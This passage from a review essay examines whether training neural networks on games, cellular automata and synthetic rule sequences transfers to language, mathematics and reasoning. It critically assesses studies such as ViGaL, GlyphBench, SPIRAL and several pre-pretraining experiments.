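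Of the systems here, AdA comes closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence, since it acquires a skill from a minute or two of experience. It also partly answers Byrnes's doubt that a network with fixed parameters can learn in its temporary activity. But AdA learned to do this by reinforcement, whereas Byrnes's doubt concerned imitation. AdA also discovered only a handful of rules over a few minutes, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could build up knowledge for years. Its efficiency is limited to the world in which it practised. Unlike a person new to XLand, who would bring useful habits from elsewhere, AdA would bring none to a card game.

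### One network for many games

The Atari games of the 1970s and 1980s differ in rules and appearance, while the games in XLand share one set of controls and one kind of scenery. Atari is therefore a harder test of whether playing many games helps with a new one. In 2022 Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues at Google trained a single transformer, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, on records of earlier AI agents playing 41 Atari games, and it learned to play the whole set at roughly human level. They then gave it a small amount of data from each of five held-out games, and it learned these better than networks that started from random parameters.

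DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues presented the same year, covered a wider range of tasks. A single network with 1.2 billion parameters learned by imitation to perform about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, stacking blocks with a robot arm, describing pictures and holding a simple conversation. Most of the game and control data came from other AI agents. The researchers also trained versions of Gato on a few tasks they had held back. Earlier training helped with some of these, mainly when it had included similar tasks, but not with the Atari game Boxing.

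In these systems, experience of many games sometimes makes a new one easier to learn, if the model also gets some training on the new one. AdA needed no such training, but its new tasks were much more like its old ones. Gato's range of skills is easy to mistake for generalisation. It could describe a picture because its training had included pictures with descriptions, and its skill at Atari played no obvious part.

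### Game-trained networks and the brains of players

Another way to study what a network has learned from a game is to compare its internal activity with the brain activity of people playing the same game. Researchers in Montreal did this in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* (2026). They scanned the brains of five people while each played Super Mario Bros. for about 15 hours. They also trained one network to play by reinforcement learning and another to imitate the players, then measured how well each network's activity on a given stretch of play predicted the players' brain activity. For comparison, they used a network trained to recognise images and one with random parameters.

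The untrained network accounted for 6% or 7% of the variation in brain activity. Game training added only one or two percentage points, so most of what the networks shared with the brain was probably a response to what was on the screen. On levels held out of training, both the predictions of brain activity and the networks' behaviour became much worse. The researchers concluded that networks trained from scratch on one game are brittle models of the brain, and that better ones would need large-scale pretraining.

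The three reviewers, whose reports the journal eLife published with the paper, had doubts about this. The untrained network's predictions also got much worse on the held-back levels, although it had not trained on any level, so game training can't be the whole cause. Those levels may have been unusual, or the statistical model linking networks to brains may have fitted the other levels too closely. The reviewers also asked whether the networks had trained for long enough. The comparison was unequal too, because the players had practised on the held-back levels and the networks had not. And the network trained on images did no better than the untrained one, which gives little support to the call for more pretraining. The study is therefore weak evidence about generalisation, although it suggests that a network can learn to play a game without becoming much more similar to human players.

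### How far up the ladder

Models that imitate players, such as Maia, can handle new positions, and so can the model that outplayed its teachers. The CoinRun and Procgen agents can handle new levels, but they need several thousand practice levels for each game. The XLand agents and AdA can handle new games if the controls, objects and kinds of rule are familiar. These agents still fall short of Chollet's stricter standard, because the developers who designed their training knew what sort of task the test would contain. In all these cases, the amount of variety in training determined the range of what the model could handle, as both the narrow-data argument and the varied-data view would predict.

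No model trained only on games has shown an improvement on a task outside games, but hardly anyone has checked, because the models' inputs and outputs rule out most such tests. Even the chess models that read and write text are limited to 32 characters chosen for recording chess. To find out whether game training has taught a network anything useful for other subjects, researchers have to train it further on those subjects and see whether it learns them faster than a network that starts from random parameters.

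## Training on abstract rules before language

Researchers have also run this kind of test with meaningless sequences generated by a simple rule, which are even further from ordinary life than chess. Much of the recent work follows *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024), which used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Under Rule 110, for example, the row 00010 becomes 00110, then 01110, then 11010 (counting cells beyond the edge as 0).

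The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language-model design, on each of several rules. They then froze everything except the input and output layers, and trained those on grid puzzles inspired by Chollet's ARC and on predicting the moves in strong players' chess games. Rules that produce uniform or repeating patterns gave the worst results on average. Complex rules, whose patterns are structured but hard to predict, gave the best results in chess. Some chaotic rules did poorly, perhaps because their output is too close to noise. Networks trained on complex rules also used earlier rows, although the current row is enough to calculate the next.

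The paper conjectures that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". This goes far beyond the evidence, since the networks still needed chess games to learn to predict chess moves, and none of the tasks involved language.

### Brackets and grids

Later experiments added training on language. In a method called pre-pretraining, a network with random parameters first learns to predict the next token in rule-generated sequences. This stage is usually short. Researchers then typically discard the parameters tied to the artificial symbols, keep the rest, and pretrain the network on text as usual.

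One source of warm-up data is k-Shuffle Dyck, a language made up of k types of brackets. Every opening bracket must have a later closing bracket of the same type, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. The next symbol after ([{ can be another opening bracket or any of the three matching closing brackets. To predict the next symbol well, a network must keep track of which brackets are still open, even if they opened hundreds of symbols ago.

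Neural cellular automata (NCA) are more varied. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12×12 grid whose cells each hold one of ten values. The rule is a small neural network with random parameters that calculates each cell's next value from the 3×3 block around it. A program cuts each grid into 36 squares of four cells and turns each square into one token, so a square containing 3, 0, 7 and 7 might become token 3077. It then joins successive grids into one long sequence. Each sequence has a new rule, which the model has to work out from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because these were too regular.

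### Ruling out simpler explanations

A warm-up gives a network more training, which could help whatever the data. The most important control therefore replaces the synthetic sequences with the same amount of ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that a warm-up on k-Shuffle Dyck, a bracket language, worked better than this control. With the bracket warm-up, a model with a billion parameters reached the same loss using 33% fewer tokens in total (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion).

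A model warmed up on random strings did worse than one with no warm-up. Bracket sequences that had the right frequencies of short symbol combinations but didn't follow the matching rule helped less than real ones. Each useful language had a best amount of warm-up, beyond which the loss on text rose again.

Another possibility is that the warm-up only brings the parameters to a convenient size. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested this by shuffling the trained parameters within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy on tests such as sorting and arithmetic fell sharply. Shuffling the symbols within the training sequences also removed the benefit, so the networks had learned something from the order of the symbols.

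### How large the gains are

Lee and colleagues warmed up models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million NCA tokens. They measured the effect on text by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The warm-up lowered perplexity by about 4 to 6% in the main experiments, and the models reached the final perplexity of models trained without it up to 1.6 times as fast. It also worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

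The effect on reasoning was less consistent. Given 32 attempts at each problem, a model solved 37.9% of school mathematics problems at least once, up from 36.6%. On varied reasoning tasks, with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The improvement in programming was too small to distinguish from chance.

Jiang and colleagues used much less synthetic data. In one experiment, a model trained first on 2.1 million tokens from simple procedures, such as removing duplicates, needed only 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss. For computer code and mathematics, the figures were 67% and 86%. Tests on very small networks suggested what models might learn from such data. Given 30 pairs of symbols and one symbol to match, a network found the right partner about 10% of the time without synthetic training and 98% of the time after training on nested brackets. Training on the cellular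 automaton Rule 110 was more useful for a form of addition, so the skills learned depended on the rule.

Formal logic offers a richer set of rules. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) generated proofs from 247 patterns of inference, such as concluding Q from "P implies Q" and P. As a warm-up, they trained a model with 254 million parameters to predict the next step in about 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text. On 17 language tasks, including word formation and reading comprehension, it reached 80% accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model with no warm-up. Its final accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% without a warm-up and 80.3% after a bracket warm-up. However, its perplexity was only 1% lower than that of the model with no warm-up.

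The comparison somewhat favours warm-ups, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up model had reached 80%. They also completed only one full run per condition. Still, the 2.5 billion extra tokens are too few to explain a saving of 36 billion by themselves.

### Grammar or retrieval?

Hu and colleagues thought that brackets help because they resemble grammar. In "the keys that the man dropped are here", the verb has to agree with a noun several words back, much as a closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. They found that, after training on text, parts of the network that had learned to handle brackets were still important for judging grammar.

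Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this explanation on larger models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (September 2026). They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on four mixtures of text, code and mathematics, using 21 billion tokens per run. The warm-up added about a billion tokens. A warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points at the three sizes, while a warm-up on ordinary text changed it by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2.

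The benefit also lasted in a longer run. A 3-billion-parameter model with the bracket warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while one without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The warm-up, which used about one billion tokens, therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less, 0.6 points on average, but was ahead at every checkpoint.

Grammar did not improve in the same way. The grammar test pairs sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" with ungrammatical versions such as "Even Bill would ever complain". Brackets raised the average score in nine of the 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, but only one of these gains was larger than the normal variation between checkpoints. At the end of a run on 100 billion tokens of web text, the warmed-up model was 15.5 points worse at grammar but 1.6 points better on the general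 benchmarks, so better grammar is unlikely to have caused the benchmark improvement.

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the warm-up instead teaches long-range retrieval, the ability to find an item much earlier in a sequence and use it. They tested this with passages in which a list of nouns appears twice. The warm-up on brackets lowered the loss on these passages in all 12 combinations, and in seven of them the improvement exceeded the variation between checkpoints. Among the general benchmarks, those that depend on a preceding passage, such as guessing its last word, improved most reliably.

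The researchers then compared different warm-ups on the 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows changes relative to no warm-up, averaged over the four text mixtures. For retrieval, a negative number is an improvement.

| Warm-up data | General benchmarks, points | Grammar, points | Retrieval, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.06 |
| Brackets with markers showing which ones match | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.04 |
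| NCA | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.08 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.59 |
| Ordinary text | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.02 |

Training on NCA grids helped about as much as training on brackets, even though the grids have no grammar. To predict the next grid, a model has to look up the corresponding cells in the previous one. Removing duplicates, which turns 1 2 2 into 1 2, requires only a record of which symbols have already appeared, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this is why the task failed to help.

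The evidence for retrieval is weaker than the evidence against grammar. Removing duplicates was one of the most useful procedures in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, possibly because they used only millions of tokens of it, not a billion. Hu and colleagues found that a language in which the second half of each string repeats the first made models worse at predicting text, although copying is a clear case of retrieval. When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one bracket experiment with three random starting points, the general scores improved every time, but the retrieval score got slightly worse in one run. That score is only a rough measure of retrieval, because it averages the loss over the whole passage, not just the repeated list.

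#### Keeping track of a changing state

A warm-up may also teach a model to follow a series of changes. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a stack contains after a sequence of instructions. A stack is a form of memory in which the last item added is the first removed, so after "add A, add B, remove, add C" it contains A and C.

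The models had 135 million and 360 million parameters, and trained on about 1% as many tokens from the stack task as from text. After further training on question answering, the smaller model's score on a test of multi-step questions rose by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Perplexity did not improve, and was slightly worse for the larger model. The improvement was specific to questions in which each step depends on the last, such as where a book's author was born, which requires first identifying the author. Questions that compare two independent facts showed no consistent gain.

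Small differences in the rule had large effects. In a queue, the first item added is the first to be removed, so the same instructions leave B and C. Models trained on queues did worse on the questions than models given no warm-up. The researchers did not establish why, and the retrieval explanation does not obviously predict this result.

### The case against a warm-up

The most serious challenge came from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026), which gave all models in each comparison the same computing budget, so any warm-up left less computing for text. It tested warm-ups on brackets, NCA, computer code and an artificial language for looking up values. None produced a lower loss on text than spending the whole budget on text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them repeatedly worked better than a synthetic warm-up.

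They also repeated one of Lee and colleagues' NCA experiments and at first found a similar benefit, a 5.4% fall in perplexity. Then they made the starting values of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, much smaller. Both models improved, but the one without a warm-up improved more, and the difference between them disappeared. When the warm-up didn't count towards the text budget, brackets and NCA still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens.

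Stern and colleagues also object to the usual text control. Most experimenters treat the text warm-up as a separate stage and reset parts of the training procedure before the main run. The reset is necessary when switching from brackets to text, but the control uses text in both stages, so the reset interrupts its training needlessly and makes it perform worse.

That objection can't explain the 21 billion tokens saved in Yamaguchi and colleagues' long run, because the comparison model had no warm-up and no interruption. The objection about starting values might explain them, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same initialisation scheme throughout. Until someone repeats their larger experiments with better-tuned starting values, it is unclear how much of the gain a developer could get without synthetic data.

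Stern and colleagues also found that models lost their skill at the synthetic tasks while training on text. Mixing the tasks into the text prevented this but did not significantly improve language performance. Shinnick and colleagues likewise found that mixing worked much less well than an early warm-up, and that training on stacks after the text did not help. An early warm-up could affect how a model learns from text even if the model later forgets the synthetic task.

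### Machinery and knowledge

These results support a distinction between knowledge of the world and transferable operations that work on any symbols, such as copying an earlier item, tracking a changing state or inferring a rule from examples. Suppose a story says that Maria hid a key in a vase and later moved it to a drawer. A model needs to track the key's location to predict where she will look for it, and training on brackets or stacks might help it learn to do that. But predicting that she wants to unlock a door requires knowing what keys are for, which the model can't learn from brackets or stacks.

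Lee and colleagues looked for some of this machinery inside the networks, in the form of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. After NCA training, a model had 22 times as many components that could find the earlier occurrence as a model with random parameters. Most of the benefit for text was in the attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence. Jiang and colleagues found instead that the other main layers, which process each position separately, were more useful for ordinary language. Many researchers think those layers store facts, so machinery and knowledge may not be in separate parts of a network.

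The need for other data was clearest when Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the training data that followed the warm-up. Warming up on brackets raised the 3-billion-parameter model's general score by 1.9 points when the later data was mainly web text, but by only 0.2 points when it was code and mathematics with no web text.

Training on brackets, which all follow a single rule, gave similar gains to training on NCA sequences, which each follow their own, so the machinery did not depend on a great variety of rules. By contrast, models in the CoinRun and linear regression experiments needed many levels or tasks to generalise. For a warm-up, the operations that a rule requires seem to matter more than the number of rules.

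Game records could plausibly teach some of the same mechanisms. A model that reads a chess game as a list of moves has to track where every piece stands, and it might reuse that ability when reading a story. The narrow-data argument is therefore too strong if it implies that nothing learned from a game can help elsewhere. But ordinary text also teaches models to copy and to track changes, so a model trained on games after pretraining already has many of these mechanisms.

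## Adding game training to a broadly trained model

In most recent experiments with games, researchers take a pretrained language model, or a vision-language model (one that also accepts images), train it briefly on games, and compare its performance on mathematics or other subjects before and after. These experiments have produced the largest reported transfer from games to other tasks. They can show whether narrow training improves a pretrained model outside the training domain, but not what an untrained network would learn from a game.

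### What a model gained from Snake

The best-known example is ViGaL, from *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. One of their two games was a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples on a 10×10 board, and a snake dies if it hits the edge, itself or its rival.

The researchers trained the model on 36,000 examples from a small separate network's games, rather than having it play whole games itself. For each example, the model received a picture of the board and a list of coordinates, reasoned in writing, and named the best move and the moves that would kill its snake. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for following the required format.

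The researchers then tested the model on three groups of visual problems: mathematics, geometry, and arithmetic about pictures of simple solid objects, such as working out how many would be left if someone took away the red ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after different kinds of training.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
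| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| RL | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| RL, no reasoning hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 | 59.5 |
| RL, random labels | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| Imitation | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 |

About 70% of the 13.2-point average gain comes from the block scenes. The mathematics score, which the paper emphasises, rose by only 1.7 points.

The score on block scenes also seems to have been easy to raise. MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers trained on mathematics, scored 79.3 on these scenes, and two other versions trained on visual reasoning problems scored above 82. Even training the model to imitate the Snake data, which made it much worse at mathematics and geometry, raised its block-scene score to 71.5. The original model was probably performing well below its ability on these pictures, and several kinds of extra training could correct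 that.

The improvement depended on rewards for correct answers. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones, training barely changed the model's average score, even though the model still saw Snake boards and had to name the best and worst moves. (The paper gives the average as 49.4, but the three scores average 50.1.)

The training prompts also contained mathematical advice written by an OpenAI model. In Snake, the prompt included instructions to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of horizontal plus vertical steps). In the second game, Rotation, the model had to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The hints for it covered coordinate axes, rotation matrices and polar coordinates, with worked examples, one of which turns a point in the wrong direction. These hints are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement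 that the model saw no equations or worked solutions during training. Without the hints, the Snake model kept most of its overall gain, but its gain in mathematics fell from 1.7 points to 0.3.

The paper also reports that a model trained on both games beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points in geometry, although MM-Eureka had trained on mathematics. The lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8%, the original model 45.6% and the game-trained model 63.3%. On the other test, MM-Eureka was ahead by 53.1% to 51.0%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have destroyed the model's ability to do geometry, so a more plausible explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read MM-Eureka's answers. If MM-Eureka had kept the original model's 45.6%, the lead would have been about 8 points. In mathematics, the game-trained model led by half a point.

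ViGaL's total score on seven Atari games rose from 1,253 to 2,251 without any training on them. This result also needs to be read with care, because the games award points on very different scales and 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. The model's score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

### Games compared with mathematics problems

In the studies of children, the benefits of chess were smaller when the comparison group also did something new. The equivalent control for a language model trained on games is a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else.

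Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) included this control in *GlyphBench*. GlyphBench is a collection of more than 360 game tasks, including mazes, dungeons, puzzles and arcade games, presented as grids of text characters with a key to the symbols. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 of these tasks. They trained two other copies in the same way, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. All the models then attempted 3,100 questions three times each. The questions came from Reasoning Gym, a set of programs that generate puzzles with checkable answers.

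The original model was right 56.04% of the time. Training on code raised this to 58.98%, training on mathematics to 62.29% and training on games to 63.48%. Training on games also helped with Reasoning Gym puzzles that are not themselves games. In a separate test with a tighter limit on answer length, accuracy on these 23 kinds of puzzle rose from 48.52% to 58.12%.

The game-trained model clearly improved on the original model, but its 1.19-point lead over the mathematics-trained model is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the lead, 0.38 to 2.02 points, accounts only for the choice of test questions. Each kind of training was run only once, and a second run could easily change the lead. The order also depended on the limit on answer length. The mathematics-trained model was ahead at limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at 16,000. The comparison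 may also favour games, because a game can supply new starting positions throughout training, whereas the mathematics run reused the same 100 problems.

The researchers found no clear benefit on more demanding tests. Accuracy on MathArena, a set of competition mathematics problems, went from 78.55% to 78.42%. On two versions of SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix faults in real software, the success rate fell from 9.60% to 7.20% on one and rose from 7.99% to 8.85% on the other. Chance could explain all three changes.

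*Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with pictures. The researchers turned video games into a question-and-answer dataset. One question, for example, shows a position in the box-pushing game Sokoban and asks where the player will be after moving left, up, down and down again. They trained four vision-language models on 5,000 questions about 20 games. The models' average scores on seven general tests, which included mathematics, charts and college-level subjects, rose by 1.04 to 2.33 points.

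The researchers also trained ViGaL's starting model on three sets of 8,000 mathematical questions, mostly geometry. These raised the average by 1.59, 1.92 and 2.87 points, compared with 2.37 for the 5,000 game questions. A mixture of games and mathematics raised it most, by 3.29 points. Games can therefore replace mathematics problems as training material, which is useful because a program can generate unlimited game questions. But because two such different subjects produced similar gains, much of the benefit probably comes from something they share, such as practice at reasoning step by step towards an answer that a program can check.

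The models in *Game-RL* improved most on the games they had trained on. They gained 6.34 to 11.70 points on new questions about those games, but only 1.16 to 3.82 on ten other games, not much more than on charts and mathematics. Tong and colleagues also compared 790 answers that one of the models gave before and after training. They found that it had become better at recognising what was in the pictures and more precise in its reasoning.

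### Larger gains in less finished models

The starting model can matter more than the game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a form of poker with only three cards) and a negotiation game. It also trained separate copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger language model. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

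| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had no post-training, and self-play improved them by 8.0 to 10.5 points. The last two had already been post-trained and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Kuhn Poker, a game with three cards, provided nine-tenths of the smallest model's improvement by itself, raising it to 43.4.

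Three-card poker seems unlikely to contain that much mathematics, and the models' results in the games suggest a simpler explanation. Against a fixed opponent, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games, fewer than the 24.5% won by a program that moved at random, so it was probably failing to state legal moves in the required form. An instruction-trained model without SPIRAL's training won an average of 57.6% of its games across six games, close to the 59.5% won by the model that had practised three of them by self-play. Self-play therefore seems to have partly substituted for ordinary post-training.

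Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that games teach reasoning habits that also help in mathematics. They had a language model label 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the game-trained model analysed a problem case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and it calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Both habits became more common in games as training went on, while mathematics scores rose. This fits their explanation, but the same pattern would appear if training had simply made the model write out more of the reasoning it already knew.

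The imitation results are more relevant to the narrow-data argument. Copying game records improved four of the five models, but copying answers about Snake had made ViGaL's model worse overall. This may be because SPIRAL's records could pass on some of the general skill of the larger language model that produced them. That model normally writes out its reasoning before it moves, whereas a human chess archive contains only the moves.

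Training on a game can also weaken a model's other abilities. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Tic-Tac-Toe. Its average on four general tests rose from 53.36 to 56.26, but its mathematics score fell from 54.6 to 49.8. The paper's largest claim is that adding games to mathematics training raised the general average from 42.00 to 57.39, but the 42.00 appears to be a mistake. The mathematics-trained model's four scores average 52.51, so the gain was about 5 points.

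### Shorter answers in the expected place

A model can score higher without reasoning better if it learns to put its answers where the scoring program looks for them. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original models often ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained ones wrote B inside a special box. Some scoring programs check the box first or read only the box. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, programs taken from public code reported an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. A program that accepted a clearly stated answer in either form found a gain of only 4.0 points on the same responses. The change of format therefore accounted for 82% of the average reported gain.

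Lyu found almost none of this effect in a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters, and the study didn't include game-trained models. But MM-Eureka's 3.8% in geometry suggests that ViGaL's comparison needs this test, which only requires running a second scoring program on saved answers.

In GlyphBench, some of the gain may come from the model finishing more answers within the token limit. The original model ran out of space in 22.55% of its attempts, even with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. After training on games, this fell to 6.54%, and the average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The share of unfinished answers fell by 16 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 7.4. If the original model would have got slightly under half of those extra answers right with more room, finishing more often would explain the whole improvement.

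Learning to finish an answer is useful, including to users who pay for tokens, but it is not the same as learning to solve a new kind of problem. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this effect alone cannot explain why the three kinds of training had different results.

### Whether training creates ability or draws it out

These findings are part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities in a language model or mostly makes the model more likely to use abilities it already has from pretraining. If it mostly draws on existing abilities, the transfer from games is better evidence about the breadth of pretraining than about games.

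#### Many attempts by the original model

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 99.5% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only the first.

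Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than the original models when k was small but worse when it was large. The original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one could add new patterns of reasoning. Xie and colleagues ran the same test on ViGaL, and there too the original model overtook the game-trained one as k grew.

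High values of k can overstate the original model's ability, though, because someone who guesses blindly among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. There is also evidence that training can take a model beyond its original limits. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that training with correct rewards took a model past the original's best of 16 attempts on newly generated calculation problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can also exceed those limits when the training follows a suitable curriculum.

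#### Gains from random rewards

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can improve at mathematics even when its rewards are random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems this way, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed, and the training drew it out.

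*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes three competing explanations. First, the training procedure may amplify a habit the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Second, the model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Third, strong models may benefit more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions the second explanation and finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. The gains were small or negative in Llama and OLMo 2 models, and they largely vanished on newer competition problems.

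In games, random feedback did not work. ViGaL's model performed about the same after training on random labels as before, and SPIRAL's training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. So the transfer from games is not just a side effect of running the training procedure. But game training may still only draw out good habits the model already has, since correct rewards may select those habits more reliably than random ones.

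Changing how a task is presented can sometimes draw out a model's ability without training. GlyphBench tests GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on Craftax, a survival game with nine floors in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights. The researchers gave the model written notes from earlier in the game and some advice about strategy, but did not train it. It earned 0.3% of the maximum reward when Craftax's own text display listed the surroundings square by square, 3.7% when it saw images, and 11.4% when it saw a map made of text characters. The same model's score therefore varied nearly fortyfold with the presentation, although these are averages over only five games and the map also stated the player's exact position.

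More reasoning raised Sol's result to 15.8%. The stronger GPT-6 Astra, also not trained on GlyphBench, reached 51.4% in the one game it played. A low game score may therefore depend less on a lack of game training than on the interface or the model's general strength.

#### Inside a model that learned Tic-Tac-Toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for new abilities inside the network. They trained three small language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose moves in Tic-Tac-Toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so the researchers could calculate the best moves in every one. Before training, the models chose a best move at most 8% of the time, even when forced to answer in the right format. After training, they chose one 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and the setup, so format explains little of the gain.

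The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read concepts from a network's internal activity, much as others had done with the chess network Maia-2. Before the game training, the classifiers were already perfect at identifying whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a position was legal. They were less accurate at identifying strategic situations, such as the need to block, and boards that were rotations or reflections of each other. Game training changed no score by more than 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

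The training made the stage of the game a much more prominent feature in the middle of the network, and made whose turn it was less prominent. Nagar and Tan concluded that the training had reorganised existing information without adding any. The models' behaviour also suggested a shallow grasp of the game. They chose matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only 57% of the time. When the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%.

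The study partly supports the view that training draws out what is already there. The models became much better players, and using old information in a new way is a reasonable description of learning a skill. The classifiers read the network's activity just before it began to write, so they would miss anything it worked out during its written reasoning. They also covered only concepts that the researchers had thought to test or had found by grouping similar positions. The study did not test whether training on Tic-Tac-Toe helped with anything else, so it doesn't show what transferred in SPIRAL, where the models were several times larger.

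### An experiment that could separate the two

If a model solves problems after game training that it never solved before, the training hasn't necessarily given it a new ability. A model that fails a problem 1,000 times in a row almost certainly has a success rate below 0.3%, but the rate may not be zero. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so it will probably fail 1,000 times in a row. If game training merely makes the model more careful, so that it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the problem in 59% of its attempts, although it could already do each step occasionally.

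A better experiment would control the pretraining. It could work as follows:

1. Choose an ability that some game requires, such as calculating expected values in Kuhn Poker. Pretrain two models from scratch on the same text, except that for one of them the researchers replace every passage that uses the ability with other text.
2. Train copies of both models on the game. Give other copies the same amount of training with random rewards, or training that only teaches the answer format.
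3. Test every copy on newly generated problems outside games. The answers should be numbers that are hard to guess, and a single scoring program should accept them in any clear form.

If game training only draws out ability a model already has, the model trained on the full text should improve on the new problems and the model trained on the filtered text should not. If game training creates ability that transfers, both models should improve. A smaller gain in the filtered model would mean that game training does both, and would show how much each effect contributes.

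None of the game studies above did this, and the filtering would be difficult because a model could piece together expected values from what it had read about averages and multiplication. Researchers could avoid the problem by inventing an operation that appears in no text, training the model on it in a game, and then giving the model word problems that use it. The models could be small, like those in the experiments with brackets and cellular automata, so the cost would be modest.

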